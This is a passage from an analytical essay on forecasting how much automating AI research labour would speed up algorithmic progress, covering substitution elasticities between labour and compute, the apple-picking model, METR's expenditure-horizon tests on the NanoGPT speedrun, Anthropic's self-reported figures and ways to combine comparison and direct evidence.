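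Such a balance may result from spending decisions. Farmers who pay for water stop irrigating when more of it hardly raises the yield, so many farms end up near the point where extra water stops helping. Laboratories that choose between salaries and chips would also move towards a mix in which both matter. If σ is well below 1, that mix is close to the bend, where the symmetry assumption fails badly. Spending decisions therefore connect our position to the shape of the curve, whereas the slow-aliens argument assumes the two are unrelated.

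We can't infer the sharpness of the bend from budgets, because every row of the table above describes a laboratory that spends equally on labour and compute today. If σ is 1, budgets keep the same proportions at every position and there is no bend.

Greenblatt and Lifland object that AI companies effectively can't pay more to get faster or much better employees. A company can hire another thousand engineers, but it can't hire one who thinks 50 times faster. It might therefore balance spending on more people against spending on more chips while speed and quality remain extremely scarce.

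The objection is sound, but extra people can partly replace extra speed, which limits how scarce speed can be. Suppose a laboratory spends a third of its research budget on people and two thirds on chips. One per cent more people is then worth half as much as one per cent more chips. With a crowding exponent of 0.4, that adds only 0.4 per cent to effective labour, so one per cent more effective labour is worth 1.25 times as much as one per cent more chips. Labour's weight is therefore about 56 per cent, rather than its 33 per cent share of the budget.

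With people working 50 times faster, this correction raises the speed-up in progress from 3.7 to 8.8 times at a σ of 1, but only from 1.5 to 2.2 times at a σ of 0.5. At the lower σ, people working 50 times more slowly would still make progress 28 times slower. The correction makes labour more important, but it would have to be much larger for the symmetry assumption to hold at a low σ. If the exponent were only 0.1, so that hiring added almost nothing, labour's weight would be 83 per cent and the speed-up at a σ of 0.5 would be about 5.5 times.

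Greenblatt and Lifland also cite the growth of compute since 2012, but this is evidence against a sharp bend only if total compute is the input that matters. In the discussion, a reader defended the view that near-frontier experiments matter instead. The reader suggested that if nobody had been allowed to run an experiment larger than AlexNet, extra chips might well have stopped helping, because there would have been too few people to plan so many small experiments.

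Greenblatt replied that an automated company could aim for smaller models. It might plan a training run of about 10^25 arithmetic operations, roughly a thousandth of the compute it could otherwise use, and so run many more experiments close to that size. He estimated that this would be the equivalent of losing a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which he didn't think was too bad. The reader found this strategy plausible but doubted that researchers can always learn what matters from small models. Experiments on models the size of GPT-2 might never have led to reasoning models or to systems that use tools, because models that weak might not have benefited from reasoning or tools.

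They also disagreed about whether labour can replace compute as well as compute can replace labour. Greenblatt suggested that a laboratory with too few people could set its chips to search automatically through huge numbers of designs. The reader accepted this but wasn't sure what the equivalent would be for a laboratory with plentiful labour and few chips. If there is none, plentiful chips would help SlowCorp more than plentiful labour would help the automated company, whose gain could then be smaller than even a mild slowdown at SlowCorp suggests. More careful theory and better-chosen experiments are the obvious ways to use extra labour in place of chips, but nobody has measured how much compute they could replace.

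How far to trust the symmetry assumption therefore depends mainly on σ, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ imply opposite errors. If σ is 2.58, their estimate for total compute, and shares are equal, 50 times more labour would speed up progress 19-fold, but 50 times less would slow it only 2.7-fold. Assuming symmetry would then greatly underestimate the effect of automation. If σ is roughly zero, their estimate for near-frontier experiments, assuming symmetry would greatly overestimate it.

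## Decide when direct evidence should override the comparison

Good direct evidence would make the symmetry assumption unnecessary. If a laboratory had measured what happens when it multiplies its research labour, nobody would need to imagine a laboratory with less. So far we have a mixture of models, interviews, a few measurements and figures that companies publish about themselves. An analyst can ask four questions to decide how far to trust each item.

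### Four tests

Direct evidence should override the comparison only if it would have come out differently at another point on the curve. A report that ideas keep getting harder to find does not meet this test, because Greenblatt and Lifland's slow aliens could report the same thing. A record of idle chips does, because a laboratory with plenty of staff would have few idle chips.

Does the direct evidence cover changes as large as the one in the forecast? A 50-fold increase in labour is more than five doublings. Suppose that labour and compute have equal weights and that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5. Doubling labour then raises research effort by a third. An analyst who saw only this doubling, and assumed that the elasticity of effort with respect to labour was constant, would expect 50 times the labour to raise effort 5.1-fold, but effort would rise only 1.96-fold.

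The weight of direct evidence depends partly on whether someone measured the response to extra research labour or inferred it. A count of AI-written code measures an input to research. Measuring the response also requires recording how much faster the algorithms improved, preferably alongside a group that had no extra labour.

A known ceiling on improvement overrides any comparison with other fields, but only for the piece of code it applies to. For example, code that already runs at 50 per cent of the possible efficiency can improve at most twofold. The ceiling limits the total gain but not the pace, so a larger workforce could still reach it much sooner.

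Evidence that would look the same at every point on the curve should not change the estimate. Evidence that covers too small a change, or that relies on inference, should still count, but with a wider margin of error.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to picking apples. Each apple is an undiscovered improvement. AI agents, meaning AI systems that work through a task on their own, pick quickly and cheaply but reach only the lower branches. People are slower but can reach the whole tree. If h is the share of apples within the agents' reach, then

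share of apples remaining = h e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) e^(−r_H x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. These rates are unrelated to r, the returns to research effort. The first term covers the low branches, where both people and agents pick, and the second covers the high branches, where only people do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents can reach 40 per cent of the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people, who would pick 63 per cent of the tree for $1 million. The laboratory should spend its first $179,000 on agents, because up to that point an extra dollar spent on agents finds more apples than one spent on people. The agents will then have picked a third of the apples, which people would have needed $405,000 to do. If the laboratory spends 50 times as much on agents, about $9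 million, they pick every apple they can reach, but people could have picked the same number for $511,000. Using 50 times as much AI labour therefore replaces only about a quarter more human work.

The standard models, in which AI multiplies researchers' productivity or replaces them, imply a lasting acceleration when AI improves. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents instead produces a jump in progress, after which people resume making progress at their old proportional rate. Cunningham and Shetty also fit the model into the Jones law, where the elasticity of human effort stays constant while the elasticity of agent effort falls as agents use up the improvements they can find.

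Their evidence comes from cases where agents improved on well-optimised code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a small language model's training over two days. It kept about 20, mostly small adjustments to settings, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, two AI-assisted entries saved about 1 per cent each. Muon, a new training method that people invented during the contest, saved 21 per cent.

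These cases show what agents could do in early 2026, but they don't establish how many apples lie within reach. Cunningham and Shetty put an agent's contribution to a problem at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. If the model is right, every generation of agents that falls short of human reach will make quick gains and then stall, and the stall would look much the same whether the next generation could reach a little more of the tree or nearly all of it.

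The model matters most for deciding what "50 times the labour" means. If the extra labour is more copies of agents that can find only some of what people can, the gain could be very small, and human research fields would be a poor comparison. If it is systems that can find everything people can, the model is no reason to reject the comparison.

Cunningham and Shetty also consider agents whose reach grows with the number of apples picked. Progress then sustains itself without people if each increase in reach exposes enough new apples to produce a larger increase. If ten extra centimetres expose 50 apples and picking those adds another 12 centimetres, growth accelerates, but if it adds only eight, growth dies away. Which happens depends on how densely improvements lie just beyond the agents' current reach, which nobody has measured.

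### What researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They imagined a company replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast, which increased labour 900-fold. Computing power for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate, and the company had enough extra to run the copies. The interviewees guessed that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, and stressed how uncertain they were.

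If the elasticity were constant, their range would imply that 50 times the labour speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5 to 5.6. The SlowCorp comparison gives a roughly similar factor of about 7.5 for Forethought's workforce, assuming Greenblatt and Lifland's penalty for crowding and a tenfold slowdown at SlowCorp. But this agreement is weak support, because both figures come from people imagining laboratories that nobody has seen.

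The researchers' reasons are more informative than their numbers. Most of them named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. A laboratory with very few researchers would probably have no such backlog, so the backlog is some evidence about our position. It would be stronger evidence if we knew how valuable the waiting experiments were, since people will queue for chips that are free to them even if they expect to learn little.

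The researchers disagreed about how far extra labour could get around the constraint. One thought that people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits further improvement. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so a better-informed workforce might run many more of that kind. Extra labour would help most with small experiments, because writing the code usually takes longer than running it. But small experiments can mislead. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which works for GPT-3 but might do nothing for GPT-2.

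In March 2024, Forethought interviewed people it knew professionally, whom it considers most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The scenario involves a large enough change to address the 50-fold question, but the response to that change is entirely inferred. An analyst can use the interviews to decide which bottlenecks to measure, but should give the range of 2 to 20 little weight.

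*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) shows how quickly such views can become outdated. Owen interviewed eight researchers and engineers for Epoch AI. Two expected agents to write code and run experiments from plain descriptions within five years, which could automate half or more of their work. Two others expected only modest help from AI, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 per cent an extremely optimistic upper bound. All eight correctly expected automation to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, but the pessimists seem to have underestimated its speed. Owen left open how far speeding up individual tasks would speed up whole projects, and the progress since then in automating coding doesn't settle that.

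Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, makes a different kind of mechanistic argument: if a little more computing power for research produced extremely rapid progress, companies would put research ahead of serving customers. Lambert expected research's share of compute to fall instead. This would be useful evidence, because companies should give research more chips when the extra compute speeds up progress more. But it concerns the returns to compute, and labour could still be scarce. Companies also need revenue from customers to pay for their chips. Lambert argues more broadly that research depends on intuition and lucky finds in messy data. Agents might do that work badly, but he doesn't measure how much it slows progress.

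### The expenditure horizon

METR (2026) proposed measuring what AI labour achieves per dollar by an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a human make the same progress on a problem. The agent makes more progress than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The measure includes the cost of experiments, and it works only while agents' returns diminish faster than people's.

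METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun. To estimate how much human work a speed-up takes, METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model judge the effort behind each entry. Both methods suggested that a 1 per cent speed-up takes very roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, and asked them to improve the record from March 2026.

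GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed no improvement after METR accounted for random variation in training times. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 per cent faster. At METR's estimated rate, people would have made it about 4 per cent faster for $10,000. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain came from changes worth adopting, because some of its other changes worked only for this exact target.

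The test gave different results for different generations of agents, and it covered a wide range of spending. For the newer models, gains rose roughly with the logarithm of spending into the thousands of dollars, so each doubling of the budget produced about the same improvement. But experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost in most runs. The curve therefore reflects labour and compute growing together, and we can't use it to estimate the effect of 50 times the labour with the same chips.

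The agents' side is measured, but the human side is largely inferred, and the horizon is very sensitive to it. If people need only $1,000 for a 1 per cent gain, Opus 4.8's horizon drops from $3,300 to $120. If they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. METR thinks the ranking of models is more reliable than the dollar values, but the ranking can change too, with GPT-5.5 slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 in the $1,000 case.

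The human record also gives a direct estimate of β, the difficulty exponent. The labour needed for each 1 per cent gain stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. That implies a β near zero, and with any positive λ the returns r would be very large. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and a single doubling of efficiency is far too little evidence to override the evidence from whole research fields. Earlier in the contest, a 1 per cent gain had cost only about $200, but people were then mostly importing ideas from elsewhere, and that figure excludes the cost of developing those ideas.

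The same contest complicates the claim that compute is the bottleneck. The two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips, and one said the bottleneck was ideas. They could test an idea almost at once, because a full training run takes less than two minutes on eight chips. At a leading laboratory, a realistic test can cost millions of dollars. The contributor and Forethought's researchers could therefore both be right about their own projects.

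METR concluded that agents working alone had barely affected progress on NanoGPT. The test doesn't measure how much agents help people, and according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, it has no results for later models, including Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

### What Anthropic reports about its own research

Anthropic has more relevant data than any outsider. In June 2026, its *When AI builds itself* said that the company was speeding up its work by delegating more of its AI development to AI. In September, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. All of this is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate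 how much of the work Claude led.

The two September findings are compatible. If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads took no human time and the mix of work stayed the same, people would have to do 74 per cent of what they did before, so their projects would go at most 1.35 times as fast. In reality, people still supervise Claude's share, though AI also helps with the rest.

AI's share of the work could also rise without any speed-up. A reader on Redwood Research's blog had earlier objected that this fraction is nearly useless as a measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. If agents run thousands of cheap experiments that nobody would have paid a person to run, AI's share of the work grows much faster than its share of the results. The 26 per cent figure shows that the input is changing quickly, but it doesn't measure how much research speeds up in response.

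A later outside assessment comes closer. According to Globaia, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, unreleased models and staff interviews between August and October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Those central figures imply that AI alone made progress about 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast, just short of a doubling. Globaia's account is second-hand, and METR described its own figures as uncertain.

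The upper figure, a 1.8-fold speed-up, gives a rough estimate of the response to labour. If AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they reported earlier in the year, the elasticity is about 0.42. If their labour instead rose eightfold, as their output of code did, the elasticity is about 0.28. Extrapolating to 50 times the labour gives a speed-up of between 3 and 5 times. But the increase in labour is self-reported and comes from a slightly different period, and both fourfold and eightfold are far below 50-fold. If σ is below 1, the gain from a 50-fold increase could be much smaller.

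In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technologist and author Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. This is a fair challenge to the view that AI already does most kinds of research well, because if it did, the results should have been rising.

One reply, from METR's paper on the expenditure horizon, is that progress in capabilities is a lagging measure, because a research gain becomes visible only once a laboratory has built it into a model. Another comes from Thomas Kwa, who argued in METR's *Notes* in July that Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code implies that coding agents alone more than double the productivity of individual researchers. For example, if a researcher's output has an elasticity of one third with respect to code, eight times as much code doubles it. Kwa's argument would fail if the additional code were less useful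 than the old. METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic has doubled is a stronger reply because it concerns results.

Naam's reading and these replies are mostly about whether an acceleration has begun, not how large the returns to research are. Flat results could mean that extra research effort achieves little, or that AI has not yet added much effort. To tell which, we need to measure effort as well as progress. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists what the companies publish, including contributor productivity at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the pace of experiments and frequency of human intervention at OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues say the biggest gaps are how fast algorithms improve inside laboratories, how research spending divides between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. With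 those figures, outsiders could replace much of the guesswork behind the calculation in which a measured response of 9 per cent fell short of a threshold of 15 per cent.

### Experiments that would measure the response

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each researcher improves algorithms. A fuller version would vary labour as well. Some teams would keep their usual staff and chips, some would get four times the labour, some four times the chips, and some both. Random assignment matters because laboratories normally give their most promising projects the most resources, which makes resources look more productive than they are.

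The next table shows how much research effort extra labour would produce under different values of σ, with equal weights on labour and compute and no extra chips.

| σ | Twice the labour | Four times the labour | 50 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.6 times | 1.96 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 2 times | 7.1 times |
| 2 | 1.46 times | 2.25 times | 16.3 times |

To tell a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 1, an experiment that only doubled labour would have to distinguish a gain of 33 per cent from one of 41 per cent, even though the two values have very different implications for a 50-fold increase. Quadrupling labour would make them easier to distinguish. But if teams' progress typically differs by about 50 per cent for reasons unrelated to resources, the laboratory would still need around 80 teams in each group to have a good chance of doing so. Few laboratories could spare that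 many teams for long enough to see results.

AI labour would be easier to vary. A laboratory can't hire 50 times as many people for a month, but it can give some projects 50 times the usual budget for running agents and withdraw it afterwards. It could keep the chips for experiments separate so that only labour changed. It could also cut the AI budget of other projects by the same factor, which would test the symmetry assumption directly. But the apple-picking model suggests that if agents can find only some kinds of improvement, the gain would level off, and an analyst could mistake this for a shortage of compute. The laboratory would need to repeat the experiment with each new generation of agents.

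A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their group would progress with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with twice both. If a manager answers 1.2, 1.3 and 1.7 times, the last answer implies a λ of about 0.77, since 2^0.77 is 1.7. The product of the first two is 1.56, which is less than 1.7, so staff and compute achieve more together than their separate effects suggest, which means that σ is below 1. But if the manager had said 1.3 for staff instead of 1.2, the product would have been 1.69 and σ would have been close to 1. Most people can't judge such small differences, so the survey would need many managers. It would still be more informative than asking how a laboratory would fare with a fiftieth of its staff, because some managers have seen their teams double.

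Researchers have done some of this work. When METR gave its NanoGPT agents four machines instead of one, they waited less and used up their AI labour budget about twice as fast. They also seemed to try slightly more ambitious experiments. That fits the idea that labour and compute complement each other, but METR calls these observations anecdotal, and it did not assign the machines at random. Ho and Whitfill also wanted tests of whether algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues partly answered that question by comparing language models of different sizes.

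Trials that compare people working with and without AI are another source of direct evidence, though METR warns that they are hard to run accurately and cites evidence that people can do worse with AI's help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes randomised comparisons of people and AI among the measures it recommends to companies, but notes that these take much more effort than surveying staff or tracking how much of the research budget goes on capital. Even a good trial of individual researchers would not show how the whole laboratory responds, because its teams compete for the same chips.

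### Combine the two kinds of evidence

An analyst with both a comparison and a direct estimate should first check that they measure the same thing. The Forethought interviews and METR's work at Anthropic are about the pace of progress, so the analyst can't average their results directly with values for r.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the comparison fields suggest an r of about 1. The analyst works with the natural logarithm of r, so that halving and doubling are equal distances from 1, and describes the comparison as a normal distribution for ln r with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.6. An experiment then produces a direct estimate for ln r of −0.5, or an r of about 0.61. If the errors in the two are independent, the weight on the direct estimate is

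(deviation of comparison)² / [(deviation of comparison)² + (deviation of direct estimate)²]

If the direct estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3, its weight is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.09), or 0.8. The combined value of ln r is then 0.8 × (−0.5), or −0.4, which makes r about 0.67. With a standard deviation of 1.2, the weight drops to 0.2 and r is about 0.90.

| Evidence | Central r | 90 per cent interval | Chance that r is above 1 | Gain in A after a 50-fold jump in effort |
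|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison only | 1 | 0.37–2.7 | 50 per cent | 50-fold |
| With direct estimate, deviation 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.43–1.04 | 7 per cent | 14-fold |
| With direct estimate, deviation 1.2 | 0.90 | 0.37–2.2 | 43 per cent | 34-fold |

The last column uses the central r and gives the gain by the time growth has returned to its old rate. The procedure is the same as Kahneman and Tversky's correction for book sales, but with a weight of 0.8 or 0.2 instead of their correlation of 0.6. Direct evidence largely replaces the comparison once its standard deviation is half the comparison's, though it never replaces it completely here.

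Choosing the deviation is the hard part. An experiment might report a statistical error of 0.3 but cover only a doubling of labour. If the analyst thinks that extending the result to a 50-fold increase adds an independent error of about 1.16, the total deviation is the square root of 0.3² + 1.16², or about 1.2. The experiment would then barely change the estimate, however carefully the laboratory ran it. The size of the added error is a judgment, but writing it down lets other people dispute it.

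The formula also assumes that the errors in the two estimates are uncorrelated. Several estimates of r for AI depend on the same measurement of how fast training efficiency improved, so an error in that measurement would push them all in the same direction. Suppose the comparison and the direct estimate have deviations of 0.6 and 0.3, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The best combination then puts all the weight on the direct estimate, so r is 0.61 instead of 0.67, and the deviation stays at 0.3.

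The analyst should work out the forecast first and then cap it at any known limit, rather than include the limit in the average. If physical limits left room for only a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, all three gains in the table would fall to tenfold.
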